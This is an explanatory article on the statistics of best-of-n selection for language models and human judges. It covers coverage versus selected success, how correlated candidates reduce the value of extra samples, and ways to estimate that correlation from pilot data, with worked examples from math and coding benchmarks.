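# Similar candidates and the value of varied generators in best-of-n selection

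## Best-of-n selection and the cost of similar candidates

Best-of-n selection is a method for getting better output from a language model or a group of people without changing either. One or more generators submit n candidates for the same task, a judge compares them, and the judge's preferred candidate becomes the output. A generator is a person, or a model with a particular prompt and sampling settings, so one model with two prompts counts as two generators. The judge may be a person, a suite of software tests, another language model, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs for quality. Some systems have no judge and instead take a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer.

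When all n candidates come from one model with one prompt, they differ only because the model picks each next word partly at random. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model would write nearly the same text n times, leaving the judge little to choose between. A higher temperature helps, but a model whose outputs cover a narrow range of ideas can still return n versions of the same one.

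The method suits the oversight of AI systems, where people have to check work that they did not do and have no time to redo. Generating another candidate takes little compute, but a person needs a lot of time to read it carefully. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that gives some idea of how much work careful checking takes. The audit covered 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which developers test coding models. OpenAI picked these problems because one of its models often failed them. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, for a total of more than 800 reviews, and another team checked whatever they flagged. Three experts had already read each problem in 2024, in work that involved 93 developers according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch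 AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself. The audit still found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. When checking takes this much work, reading ten nearly identical candidates wastes the reviewers' time.

### Coverage and selected success

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but the 8 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. Five candidates give the answers 41, 41, 33, 41 and 37. The three answers of 41 count the overlap twice, and the 37 comes from subtracting the multiples of 24 instead of 12.

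Coverage, which many papers call pass@n, is the share of tasks on which at least one of the n candidates is correct. This task counts towards coverage because one candidate has 33. Selected success is the share of tasks on which the chosen candidate is correct, so it also depends on the judge. On this task, a majority vote returns 41 and fails, a random pick succeeds one time in five, and a judge who writes out the multiples finds the 33. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) expresses the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the judge selects it given that it exists. Extra candidates can directly raise only the first factor, and they may lower the second.

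Anyone who has logged N candidates for a task, c of them correct, can estimate coverage for any smaller n without drawing again. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used the standard formula, averaged over tasks:

coverage at n = 1 − (N − c choose n) / (N choose n)

The fraction is the chance that n candidates picked at random from the log are all wrong. For the five candidates above, the chance that at least one is right is 20% at n = 1, 40% at n = 2 and 100% at n = 5.

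### Four kinds of similarity

Now suppose the same task has ten candidates from a model that gets it right in 40% of independent attempts, and consider three pools the judge might receive.

In the varied pool, the ten attempts count in different ways. Some add and subtract as above, some list the numbers, and some count four qualifying numbers in each block of twelve. Four arrive at 33, three at 41, two at 37 and one at 25. A vote returns the right answer, 33, even though six of the ten candidates are wrong, because the wrong answers are split among three numbers.

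The copied pool holds ten versions of a single attempt, with small changes in wording and punctuation. They are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that the pool contains a correct candidate is 40%, the same as for one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

The shared-error pool is the most troublesome for a judge. One candidate uses an equation, another a table, a third a short program, and the rest various kinds of prose, but all ten stop after adding 25 to 16. A hurried reader sees ten apparently separate routes to 41 and mistakes the agreement for confirmation.

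Suppose also that the judge gives each candidate a mark out of ten, partly for clear working. The pools might then compare as follows.

| Pool | Text | Answers | Judge's scores | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | different | 33, 41, 37, 25 | 3 to 9 | four right, six wrong |
| Copied | nearly identical | one answer | all 6 | all right or all wrong |
| Shared-error | different | 41 only | 4 to 8 | all wrong |

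Candidates can be similar in text, answers, scores or correctness. Similar text is the easiest to notice, but it is a poor guide to the other three, as the shared-error pool shows. The result of a vote depends on how many candidates give the same answer. Similar scores limit a judge who ranks candidates, because if all ten get a 6, taking the highest is a random pick. Differences in score help only if they follow correctness, and in the shared-error pool they follow layout. Coverage depends on how similar the candidates are in correctness. They can all be wrong even when their answers differ, as when ten candidates give ten different wrong numbers.

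Unlike the other comparisons, a correlation of correctness needs many tasks, and its value depends on which tasks are included. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed a public log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems (the MATH-500 set) 256 times in each of five sessions. Pooled over all the problems, the correctness of two attempts at the same problem correlated at about 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were easier than others. With the problem held fixed, the correlation within a session was close to zero (0.0007), so the attempts behaved as independent ones.

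The answers were nonetheless heavily concentrated. Bay and Yearick measure concentration by the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Ten equally common answers give 10, while two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 1.2. For 256 attempts, the median was about 13. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, and the vote was correct on 45%. On more than half of the problems the vote got right, the model was correct less than half the time, but its errors were scattered, as they are in the varied pool. The similarity of the wrong answers can therefore matter as much to a vote as the number of right ones.

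### The repeated-sampling experiment of 2024

Brown and colleagues ran the experiment that did the most to compare coverage with selected success. They measured how much a model improves when given more attempts, using five sets of tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), competition problems written for a proof checker (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests), and 300 software issues from public Python repositories (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 candidates per problem from each of two Llama 3 models. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than those models accept, so they instead ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct inside Moatless Tools, an open-source framework that lets a model search and edit a code repository. They stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. Each of these attempts was a full multi-turn session with no access to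 the others. The prompt and settings stayed the same throughout, so the only variety came from sampling at a positive temperature.

A single attempt resolved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one passed the tests on 56% of issues. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 43%. Most of the 250 attempts added very little. The first four extra attempts raised the rate by nearly 14 points, to 29.62%, and the next 245 raised it by about 26.

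The 56% is a coverage figure. It is also the success rate after selection only because the candidates were judged by the benchmark's own test suite, which defines a correct fix. Developers typically lack tests that expose a bug when it is first reported, as Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *What's in a Benchmark?*. The suite also gave inconsistent verdicts on the same candidate for 11.3% of the problems, and more attempts make it more likely that a wrong candidate passes by luck. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without those problems and got similar results, so this kind of luck does not explain the rise.

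GSM8K and MATH had no test suite to pick out the right answer, and on these benchmarks coverage kept rising with more candidates while selected success barely improved. Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model that picked its highest-scoring candidate, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000, but the largest gain in success from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In terms of Iyengar's product, the chance of selecting a correct candidate when one existed fell from about 49% to about 42%. The plateau begins beyond several hundred samples according to the paper's abstract and at around 100 according to its main text, but in either case thousands more candidates added almost nothing to selected success.

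Majority voting plateaus because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand draws does not change which answer is the most common. The reward model's failure is harder to justify, because the correct answers usually came with sound working that a judge could recognise. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct GSM8K solutions by hand and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those on problems that the generator seldom solved. At least on these easier problems, a better judge could have used that reasoning to identify correct answers, so the plateau reflects the selection methods of 2024 rather than a limit on selection in general.

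Developers have since largely moved from SWE-bench Lite to SWE-bench Verified. Martinez and Franch counted 79 entries on Lite's public leaderboard by 18 September 2025. The best scored 60.3%, and the newest was from 27 June. The SWE-bench site still lists Lite as a subset "curated for less costly evaluation", and some researchers use it for that purpose. For example, O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, ran six recent models on a sample of 32 Lite tasks, of which 31 were usable, and five of the six solved at least 12.

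OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the published fixes or problem texts. Epoch AI now labels the set "Flawed". Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set for flaws too. Lite and Verified are both subsets of the original SWE-bench, so Lite probably has the same problems with faulty tests and training-data contamination. A model that can reproduce a published fix gains little from a second attempt, so neither set is a good measure of how much extra candidates help a current model.

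### Another draw or another generator

Brown and colleagues varied the number of draws but not the generator. Someone with a fixed budget can vary both, and so has to decide when a candidate from a different generator is worth more than another from the same one.

A model's average solve rate is a poor guide to its coverage over repeated attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on the MATH sample. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculated 61% from the measured solve rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. After a few draws, most of the unsolved problems are ones the model almost never solves, so its solve rate on the remaining problems is far below its average.

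Iyengar shows that a draw from a new generator adds more coverage than another draw from the old one if the new generator does better on the tasks that the old one still fails. Suppose generator A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never the other 40. Another draw from A adds nothing. Generator B solves only 30 tasks, but 10 of them are among A's failures, so a single draw from B raises coverage from 60% to 70%. Generator C solves 55 tasks and is much stronger than B, but it adds nothing because A already solves all of them. Real generators succeed some of the time on most tasks, so the comparison has to weight each task by the chance that every draw from A has failed on it. A gain in coverage helps only if the judge can recognise the new correct candidates, and the voting results on MATH give no reason to assume that it can.

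In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, one attempt at a software issue cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so adding a Claude candidate was worthwhile only if it helped more than the 23 extra DeepSeek candidates the same money would buy. A DeepSeek candidate from a new prompt would have cost about the same as one from the old prompt, so it would have had to beat only about one more candidate from the old prompt. A human judge changes the comparison, because a careful reading costs far more than either attempt and each of the 23 extra DeepSeek candidates would need one.

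## Calculating what similar candidates are worth

Choosing between another draw from the same generator and a draw from a new one requires a measure of similarity. Two such measures can differ greatly for the same pool. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the n correlated draws do. The number of equivalent independent draws is how many independent candidates would have the same expected best score as the n correlated ones. For 100 candidates whose scores correlate at 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2, but the number of equivalent independent draws is about 16.

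### Where the correlation lies

One model's separate attempts at a task are independent draws when the prompt and settings are fixed, as the near-zero correlation that Bay and Yearick measured suggests. But the attempts share whatever the model knows or gets wrong about the task. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that correctness therefore correlates across problems, even though the attempts at each problem are independent. Suppose a model nearly always solves problems about fractions and nearly always fails problems about probability. If one attempt at an unknown problem is right, the problem is probably about fractions, so the next attempt at it will probably be right too.

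The size of a correlation thus depends on what varies. It is zero when the task and the generator are both fixed. If the task varies, the correlation includes differences in difficulty, and if the generator varies, it includes differences in ability. Ignoring this can lead an analyst to misread the result. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same responses repeatedly. Over all the responses, each of the two models that reason by default gave verdicts that seemed far more correlated than those of the other models. The difference disappeared when the paper calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. An accurate judge accepts nearly every correct response and rejects nearly every wrong one, so its verdicts agree even if its mistakes are independent.

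For best-of-n selection on a single task, the task stays fixed and the generator varies. Each candidate's score then has three parts:

score = μ + g + e

Here μ is the mean score on this task over all the generators under consideration. The generator effect g is the distance between this generator's own average and μ, and e is the candidate's deviation from its generator's average. Write σ_b² for the variance of g between generators, σ_w² for the variance of e within a generator, and σ² for their sum. Two candidates from the same generator share g and nothing else, so their covariance is σ_b² and their correlation is

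ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

If the generators' averages have a standard deviation of 6 points and candidates from one generator have a standard deviation of 8 points around its average, then σ is 10 and ρ is 36/100, or 0.36.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 40.94% of the variance in the originality of output to the choice of model, 36.43% to the prompt and 10.56% to repeated sampling from one model. For fluency, meaning the quantity of output, the shares were 51.25%, 4.22% and 33.70%. A generator is a model with a prompt, so the model and prompt shares both belong to g. Excluding the 11% or 12% of variance that falls under none of these three headings, ρ is about 0.88 for originality and 0.62 for fluency. Two candidates from the same model with different prompts have only the model's share in common, so their correlation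 is about 0.47 for originality and 0.57 for fluency. Changing the prompt therefore makes candidates much less alike in originality but only slightly less alike in fluency. These values hold for the models and prompts in that experiment, and a set of near-identical prompts would give a smaller prompt share.

### The effective sample size

Suppose someone picks a generator at random, draws n candidates from it and averages their scores to estimate μ. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so after division by n² the variance of the average is

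σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k independent scores has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. More draws average out the deviations e, but every draw contains the same g, so the error from picking an unusual generator remains.

The term in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people in the same neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to several texts by the same writer, and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for n when clusters differ in size. Even a low correlation matters in large clusters. At ρ = 0.1, nine draws are worth five independent ones, and no number of draws is worth more than ten.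 Bay and Yearick calculate that at this correlation the 10th draw adds about 0.25 of an independent observation and the 100th adds less than 0.01.

The same formula applies to correctness when the task varies and the generator stays fixed. For two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and MATH, Bay and Yearick estimated correlations between 0.41 and 0.61, so an evaluator learns about as much about a model's average accuracy from the 10,000 attempts per problem as from two independent ones. Yu and colleagues found that 32 attempts per problem on GSM8K reached 96% to 98% of the limit for three model families. Adding problems therefore improves an estimate of a model's accuracy more than making further attempts at the old ones, which contributes almost nothing.

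With several generators, two correlations enter: ρ_w for candidates from the same generator and ρ_b for candidates from different ones. The correlation between generators need not be zero, since they may be one model with different prompts. Suppose each generator supplies k of the n candidates. Every candidate then has k − 1 companions from its own generator and n − k from the others, so

effective sample size = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ_w + (n − k)ρ_b]

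With one generator, k equals n and the formula reduces to the earlier one. As the number of generators grows, the limit becomes 1/ρ_b. Bay and Yearick show that if the correlation varies from pair to pair, the mean correlation replaces ρ in the original formula, provided all the candidates have the same variance.

A majority vote also depends on an average, so *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) applies the effective sample size to voting. It scores a vote as +1 for the right answer, −1 for the most common wrong answer and 0 for anything else. The right answer wins when the average is positive. Suppose each voter gives the right answer with probability 50% and the leading wrong answer with probability 30%. Under the paper's normal approximation, 100 independent votes pick the right answer about 99% of the time. If the votes correlate at 0.1, the figure falls to about 76%,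 and adding more votes cannot raise it above 77%.

A judge who keeps the best candidate is not averaging scores, so the effective sample size does not directly measure how far the top score lies above the rest. Using it for that purpose usually makes a pool of similar candidates look much worse than it is.

### The expected best score

Take n scores that are normally distributed with mean μ, standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair. For a correlation of zero or more, each score has the same distribution as

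μ + σ√ρ · Z₀ + σ√(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

where Z₀ is one standard normal variable common to the whole pool and Zᵢ is another that belongs to candidate i alone. The common term raises or lowers all n scores together, so it has no effect on which candidate wins. Its average is zero, so it also drops out of the expected best score:

expected best = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) · m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain the moments of ranked, equally correlated normal scores from the independent case. Since σ√(1 − ρ) equals σ_w, the gain from repeated draws depends only on the spread within the generator.

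m_n has no simple exact formula. Its value is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives short Python code for the expected gap between the best and worst scores, which is 2m_n. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing m_n and credits Blom with a convenient approximation, in which m_n is the point below which a fraction (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) of the normal distribution lies. Inverting this approximation gives the equivalent independent draws as (0.375 + 0.25p)/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the normal distribution below m_n√(1 − ρ).

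For 100 candidates at ρ = 0.5, the first step gives 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77. About 96.2% of the normal distribution lies below 1.77, and the last step gives 16, so the 100 candidates are worth about as much as 16 independent ones. The values at other correlations are as follows.

| ρ, with n = 100 | Expected best above the mean | Equivalent independent draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
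| 0 | 2.51σ | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.38σ | about 70 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.77σ | about 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.12σ | about 5 | 1.25 |

As the number of candidates grows, the number of equivalent independent draws pulls further ahead of the effective sample size, because it has no upper limit. At ρ = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the equivalent independent draws from 16 to about 56, but the effective sample size only from 1.98 to 2.00. The number of equivalent independent draws grows very roughly as n to the power 1 − ρ.

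In the example with standard deviations of 6 and 8 points, ten draws from one randomly chosen generator have an expected best score 12.3 points above μ, and one draw from each of ten unrelated generators gives 15.4. But someone who already knows that a generator averages 6 points above μ on this kind of task can expect 18.3 from ten draws of it, and so does better to keep drawing from that one. The penalty for similarity is an average over good and bad generators, and knowing which ones are good can help more than variety.

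Negative correlation would help a little, but in all but very small pools, nearly all the benefit comes from removing positive correlation. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives a version of the split into shared and separate parts that also covers correlations below zero, where the factor √(1 − ρ) exceeds one. However, n scores cannot all correlate with one another below −1/(n − 1), which limits the gain. Two candidates with perfectly opposed scores gain 41% over two independent ones, while ten candidates can gain at most about 5% from negative correlation.

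The factor is exactly √(1 − ρ_w) when all the candidates come from a single generator, and exactly √(1 − ρ_b) when each comes from a different one. The cases in between need simulation or an approximation. The next table uses the variance shares for originality to compare ways of drawing 100 candidates from one model. It assumes normally distributed scores and prompts as varied as those in the experiment, and the middle two rows are approximate. An independent draw here means one from a new model with a new prompt.

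| Prompts × candidates per prompt | Equivalent independent draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | about 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 × 50 | about 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | about 11 | 2.0 |
| 100 × 1 | about 18 | 2.1 |

Moving from ten prompts to a hundred raises the worth of the pool for the best score by more than half, even though ten prompts look as good as a hundred by effective sample size. Part of that gain comes from some prompts being better than others, so a user who has already found a good prompt has less to gain than the table suggests.

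*LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of generated instructional videos for laboratory work, shows how much variation among a single generator's samples can matter. On 40 tasks, counting the best of three samples per task instead of a single sample raised MiniMax H3's score from 55.3 to 57.8. It raised Seedance 2.0's score by 14.0 points and Wan 3.0's by 11.1, putting both ahead of H3, which had led the benchmark on single samples. A buyer who compares average scores would pick H3, the model that benefits least from selection.

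### Non-normal scores and duplicates

The H3 result also shows that the normal formula fails when a generator's samples tie on most tasks and differ widely on a few, because a standard deviation describes such a generator poorly. H3's original sample was still the best, or tied for best, on 95% of the tasks. If three samples from the same generator never tied, the original would be the best about a third of the time, so H3's samples must have tied on nearly every task. The whole gain came from two of the 40 tasks, where the score rose by about 50 points on average.

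The factor √(1 − ρ) holds whenever each score is a common part plus an independent deviation with the same distribution for every candidate, even if the scores are not normal. The shape of that distribution does change m_n, and the effect is large when n is large. The following values are in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution of the deviations | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
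| Uniform, with a fixed top score | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Exponential, with a long upper tail | 1.93 | 4.19 |

When many candidates score close to the maximum mark, the last 90 of 100 draws add little. If a few candidates are far better than the rest, as may happen with research ideas or product names, those 90 draws can add more than the first ten did. Gwern notes that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution. The family depends on the upper tail of the scores, which a small pilot hardly samples. If scores aren't normal, simulating from logged scores is a safer way to find the equivalent independent draws than using the table for normal scores.

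Correlation does not determine the expected maximum either. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the largest expected maximum that a given total variance allows. The paper is about errors in scores, but the mathematics applies to any variables with mean zero. The expected best of ten independent scores with the same distribution is at most 2.06σ, while the expected best of ten scores that are merely uncorrelated can reach 2.85σ. The pool that reaches 2.85σ has one candidate, picked at random, far above the other nine, and a shift common to all ten cancels the negative correlation that this would otherwise create. A judge would gain far more from this pool than from the independent one, although both have ρ = 0.

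The formula for the best score misleads most when candidates are exact duplicates. Suppose a pool of 100 contains ten independent candidates, each appearing ten times. Copying cannot raise the maximum, so the pool is worth exactly ten independent draws. But the average pairwise correlation is only 0.09, and using ρ = 0.09 in the factor √(1 − ρ) makes the pool appear to be worth more than 70. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally similar, but here a few pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated.

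The effective sample size is right in this example, at ten, only because every candidate has the same number of copies. If one candidate appears 91 times and the other nine appear once each, the effective sample size falls to 1.2, although the best score is still the best of ten. Removing exact duplicates first and setting n to the number of distinct candidates fixes this.

### Coverage of right-or-wrong tasks

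A test suite often returns only a pass or a fail, and then the best score in a pool is a pass if any candidate passes. Let θ be a generator's chance of success on a task. Given the task, the attempts are independent, so all n fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Tasks differ in difficulty, so θ varies from task to task, and coverage is

coverage at n = 1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over tasks. The tempting shortcut is to put the average success rate s into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The shortcut is right for one attempt. For two or more it is too high unless every task is equally hard.

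The reason is Jensen's inequality. For n of two or more, the graph of (1 − θ)ⁿ against θ is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. The average height of a convex curve over several points is at least its height at their average, and greater if the points differ. When success rates differ between tasks, the average chance that all attempts fail is therefore greater than the shortcut implies. Suppose the success rate is 90% on one task and 10% on another. The chance that two attempts both fail is 1% on the easy task and 81% on the hard one, or 41% on average, so coverage is 59%. The shortcut uses the average success rate of 50% and gives 75%. The second attempt adds little on the easy task, because the first has usually succeeded, and it seldom succeeds on the hard one.

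The gap that Iyengar found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH has the same cause. The shortcut gives 96% coverage, while the measured solve rates give 61%. Most of the gap comes from the 44 problems, out of 128, that the model almost never solves. If the model never solved them at all, its overall solve rate of 27% would mean a rate of about 41% on the other 84. If those 84 were equally hard, ten attempts would solve nearly all of them, and coverage would be about 65%. The remaining four points or so come from differences in difficulty among the 84.

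Using the effective sample size does not fix the shortcut. Bay and Yearick put the correlation of correctness for this model on these problems at 0.48. At that correlation, ten attempts have an effective sample size of 1.9, and 1 − 0.73^1.9 gives about 45%, well below the true 61%. With 10,000 attempts, the same method gives 48%, but the measured coverage is 98%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials a first-order heuristic, and recommends the beta-binomial model as the principled method.

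In that model, θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average success rate is s = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen task is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). The probability that all n attempts fail is a product of n fractions:

E[(1 − θ)ⁿ] = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

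The first fraction is the chance that a single attempt fails. Each later fraction is closer to 1 than the one before, because a task still unsolved after several attempts is probably hard. For large n, the product shrinks as a power law, in proportion to n^(−α). If all tasks had a success rate of 27%, a little over two extra attempts would halve the share of unsolved tasks, no matter how many attempts had already been made. Under the power law, each halving requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/α).

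For the MATH example, s = 0.27 and ρ = 0.48 give α = 0.29 and β = 0.79. The model then predicts 59% coverage at ten attempts, close to the 61% from the measured rates. It underestimates coverage at larger numbers of attempts, predicting 79% at 100 and 94% at 10,000, where Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.4%. In the model, each halving of the unsolved share takes about eleven times as many attempts, whereas the measured share halved with roughly every fourfold increase between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

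An average and a correlation determine α and β, but they reflect all the tasks, whereas coverage at large n depends almost entirely on the hardest ones. Iyengar shows that the exponent of the power law comes from the distribution of success rates close to zero. Two generators with the same average and correlation can therefore have similar coverage at ten attempts but very different coverage at 10,000.

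If the generator has no chance of solving some tasks, coverage levels off below 100%. At most two of the 128 MATH problems can be of that kind, since 10,000 attempts solved the other 126, including nearly all of the 44 that the model almost never solves. A log of ten attempts is too short to separate impossible problems from very hard ones, because a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of remaining unsolved after ten.

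## Measuring similarity in a pool of candidates

The formulas for coverage and the best score need an average success rate, a correlation and some idea of how the hardest tasks behave. A small labelled pilot run can supply these. The steps are to collect candidates, label them, group equivalent answers, estimate the correlations, and plot coverage or the best score against n.

### Collecting and labelling a pilot

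The pilot should use the same prompts, temperature and tools as the main run, on a random sample of the tasks the system will face. The log should record each candidate's task, generator, session, full text and score.

Extra tasks usually improve an estimate of correlation more than extra attempts per task do. Yu and colleagues estimated the correlation of correctness for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K at 0.604 from four attempts per problem and 0.586 from 32. Measuring rare successes and rare answers takes more attempts per task, so a sensible pilot would include four or five attempts at each of many tasks and fifty or more at each of a few chosen at random.

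Labels should come from the most reliable check available, which is rarely the judge that will make the selection. If that judge favours long answers, its scores will depend on length, and so will any correlation calculated from them. Human labellers should not know which generator wrote each answer.

Grouping equivalent answers matters because counting 0.5, 1/2 and "one half" separately makes a pool look more varied than it is. For open-ended text, the analyst has to decide what counts as equivalent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two automatic methods. One is a classifier from the NoveltyBench benchmark, trained on human annotations to predict whether two outputs are functionally equivalent. The other groups texts by entailment, or whether one text implies another.

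Once the answers are grouped, the effective number of answers is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. The varied pool in the counting example had four answers of 33, three of 41, two of 37 and one of 25. The squared shares add up to 0.30, which gives 3.3 effective answers. In a small pool this figure is too low, because it counts each candidate as matching itself. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different candidates, 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 match, so a better estimate is 90/20, or 4.5. If no pair matches, the pilot is too small to give an estimate.

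### Estimating ρ from a table of successes

Suppose one generator makes five attempts at each of six tasks, with these results.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the 30 attempts are correct. The analysis-of-variance estimator compares two measures of spread. The first is the mean square between tasks, MSB. To get it, take each task's distance from the overall success rate, square it, add up the squares, multiply by the number of attempts per task, and divide by the number of tasks minus one. Here the squares add up to 0.70, so MSB is 5 × 0.70/5 = 0.70. The second is the mean square within tasks, MSW. A task with success rate p contributes 5p(1 − p), the contributions add up to 4.0, and the divisor is 6 × (5 − 1) = 24, so MSW is 0.167. With k attempts per task,

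ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (k − 1)MSW] = 0.533/1.367 = 0.39

If every task were equally hard, MSB and MSW would be about the same and ρ would be near zero. If the generator always solved some tasks and never solved the others, MSW would be zero and ρ would be 1. The method was first developed for continuous scores, but *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a health study from northern Tanzania, cites earlier work in which it also performed well on yes-or-no outcomes.

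The beta-binomial estimator instead uses the values of α and β that make the observed counts most probable. With α = β = 1, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and so is every count from 0 to 5. Each count occurs exactly once in the table, so no other values fit better, and ρ = 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33.

Counting pairs also gives 0.33. Both attempts are correct in a third of same-task pairs, compared with a quarter if attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of being correct. The excess is 1/12 and the largest possible excess is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/3. The analysis-of-variance figure is higher because it divides by the number of tasks minus one, which makes a noticeable difference with six tasks but very little with 200.

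Neither figure is precise. The standard 95% interval for the analysis-of-variance estimate, which assumes normal scores and is only rough here, runs from about 0.06 to 0.84. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that the analysis-of-variance estimator tends to be too low. It also reports that when the true correlation is 0.5, the maximum-likelihood estimator needs 100 observations, such as 20 subjects with five ratings each, to keep its bias within 10%. A narrow interval requires many more tasks than that.

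Differences in difficulty can produce all of this correlation, as the earlier pair of tasks with success rates of 90% and 10% shows. Two independent attempts are both correct with probability 0.81 on the easy task and 0.01 on the hard one, for an average of 0.41. If the success rate were 50% on both tasks, that average would be 0.25. The correlation is therefore (0.41 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.64.

### Published estimates

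Bay and Yearick estimated the following correlations, listed by model and benchmark, from the logs of Brown and colleagues. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling whole problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Average success | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
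| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48% | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

These values reflect differences in difficulty. Bay and Yearick found a near-zero correlation within a session on MATH-500 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009) in a separate check of whether a problem's success rate varied across the five sessions by more than chance allows. That correlation does not show how often the answers repeated, with a median of only about 13 effective answers in 256 attempts. The accuracy of the vote levelled off at around 64 attempts.

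The paper is a preprint, and its data come from 2024 Llama models on mathematics problems, so its numbers are a poor default for a current model or another kind of task. The estimate can be negative on a benchmark where a model solves nearly everything, and Bay and Yearick advise setting negative estimates to zero.

Other estimates vary widely. Yu and colleagues found 0.45 to 0.60 on GSM8K for three small models, and 0.79 for one of them on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, report 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of retrieval and reasoning questions, and 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. A pilot on the actual tasks is therefore worthwhile.

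These are all correlations across tasks. To predict the best score on a single task, the analyst needs the correlation between candidates from the same generator with the task fixed. The same estimator works if candidates are grouped by generator instead of by task, but the pilot must then include several generators, and the correlation must be calculated within each task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between task averages as differences between systems, which raises the correlation above its value on any individual task.

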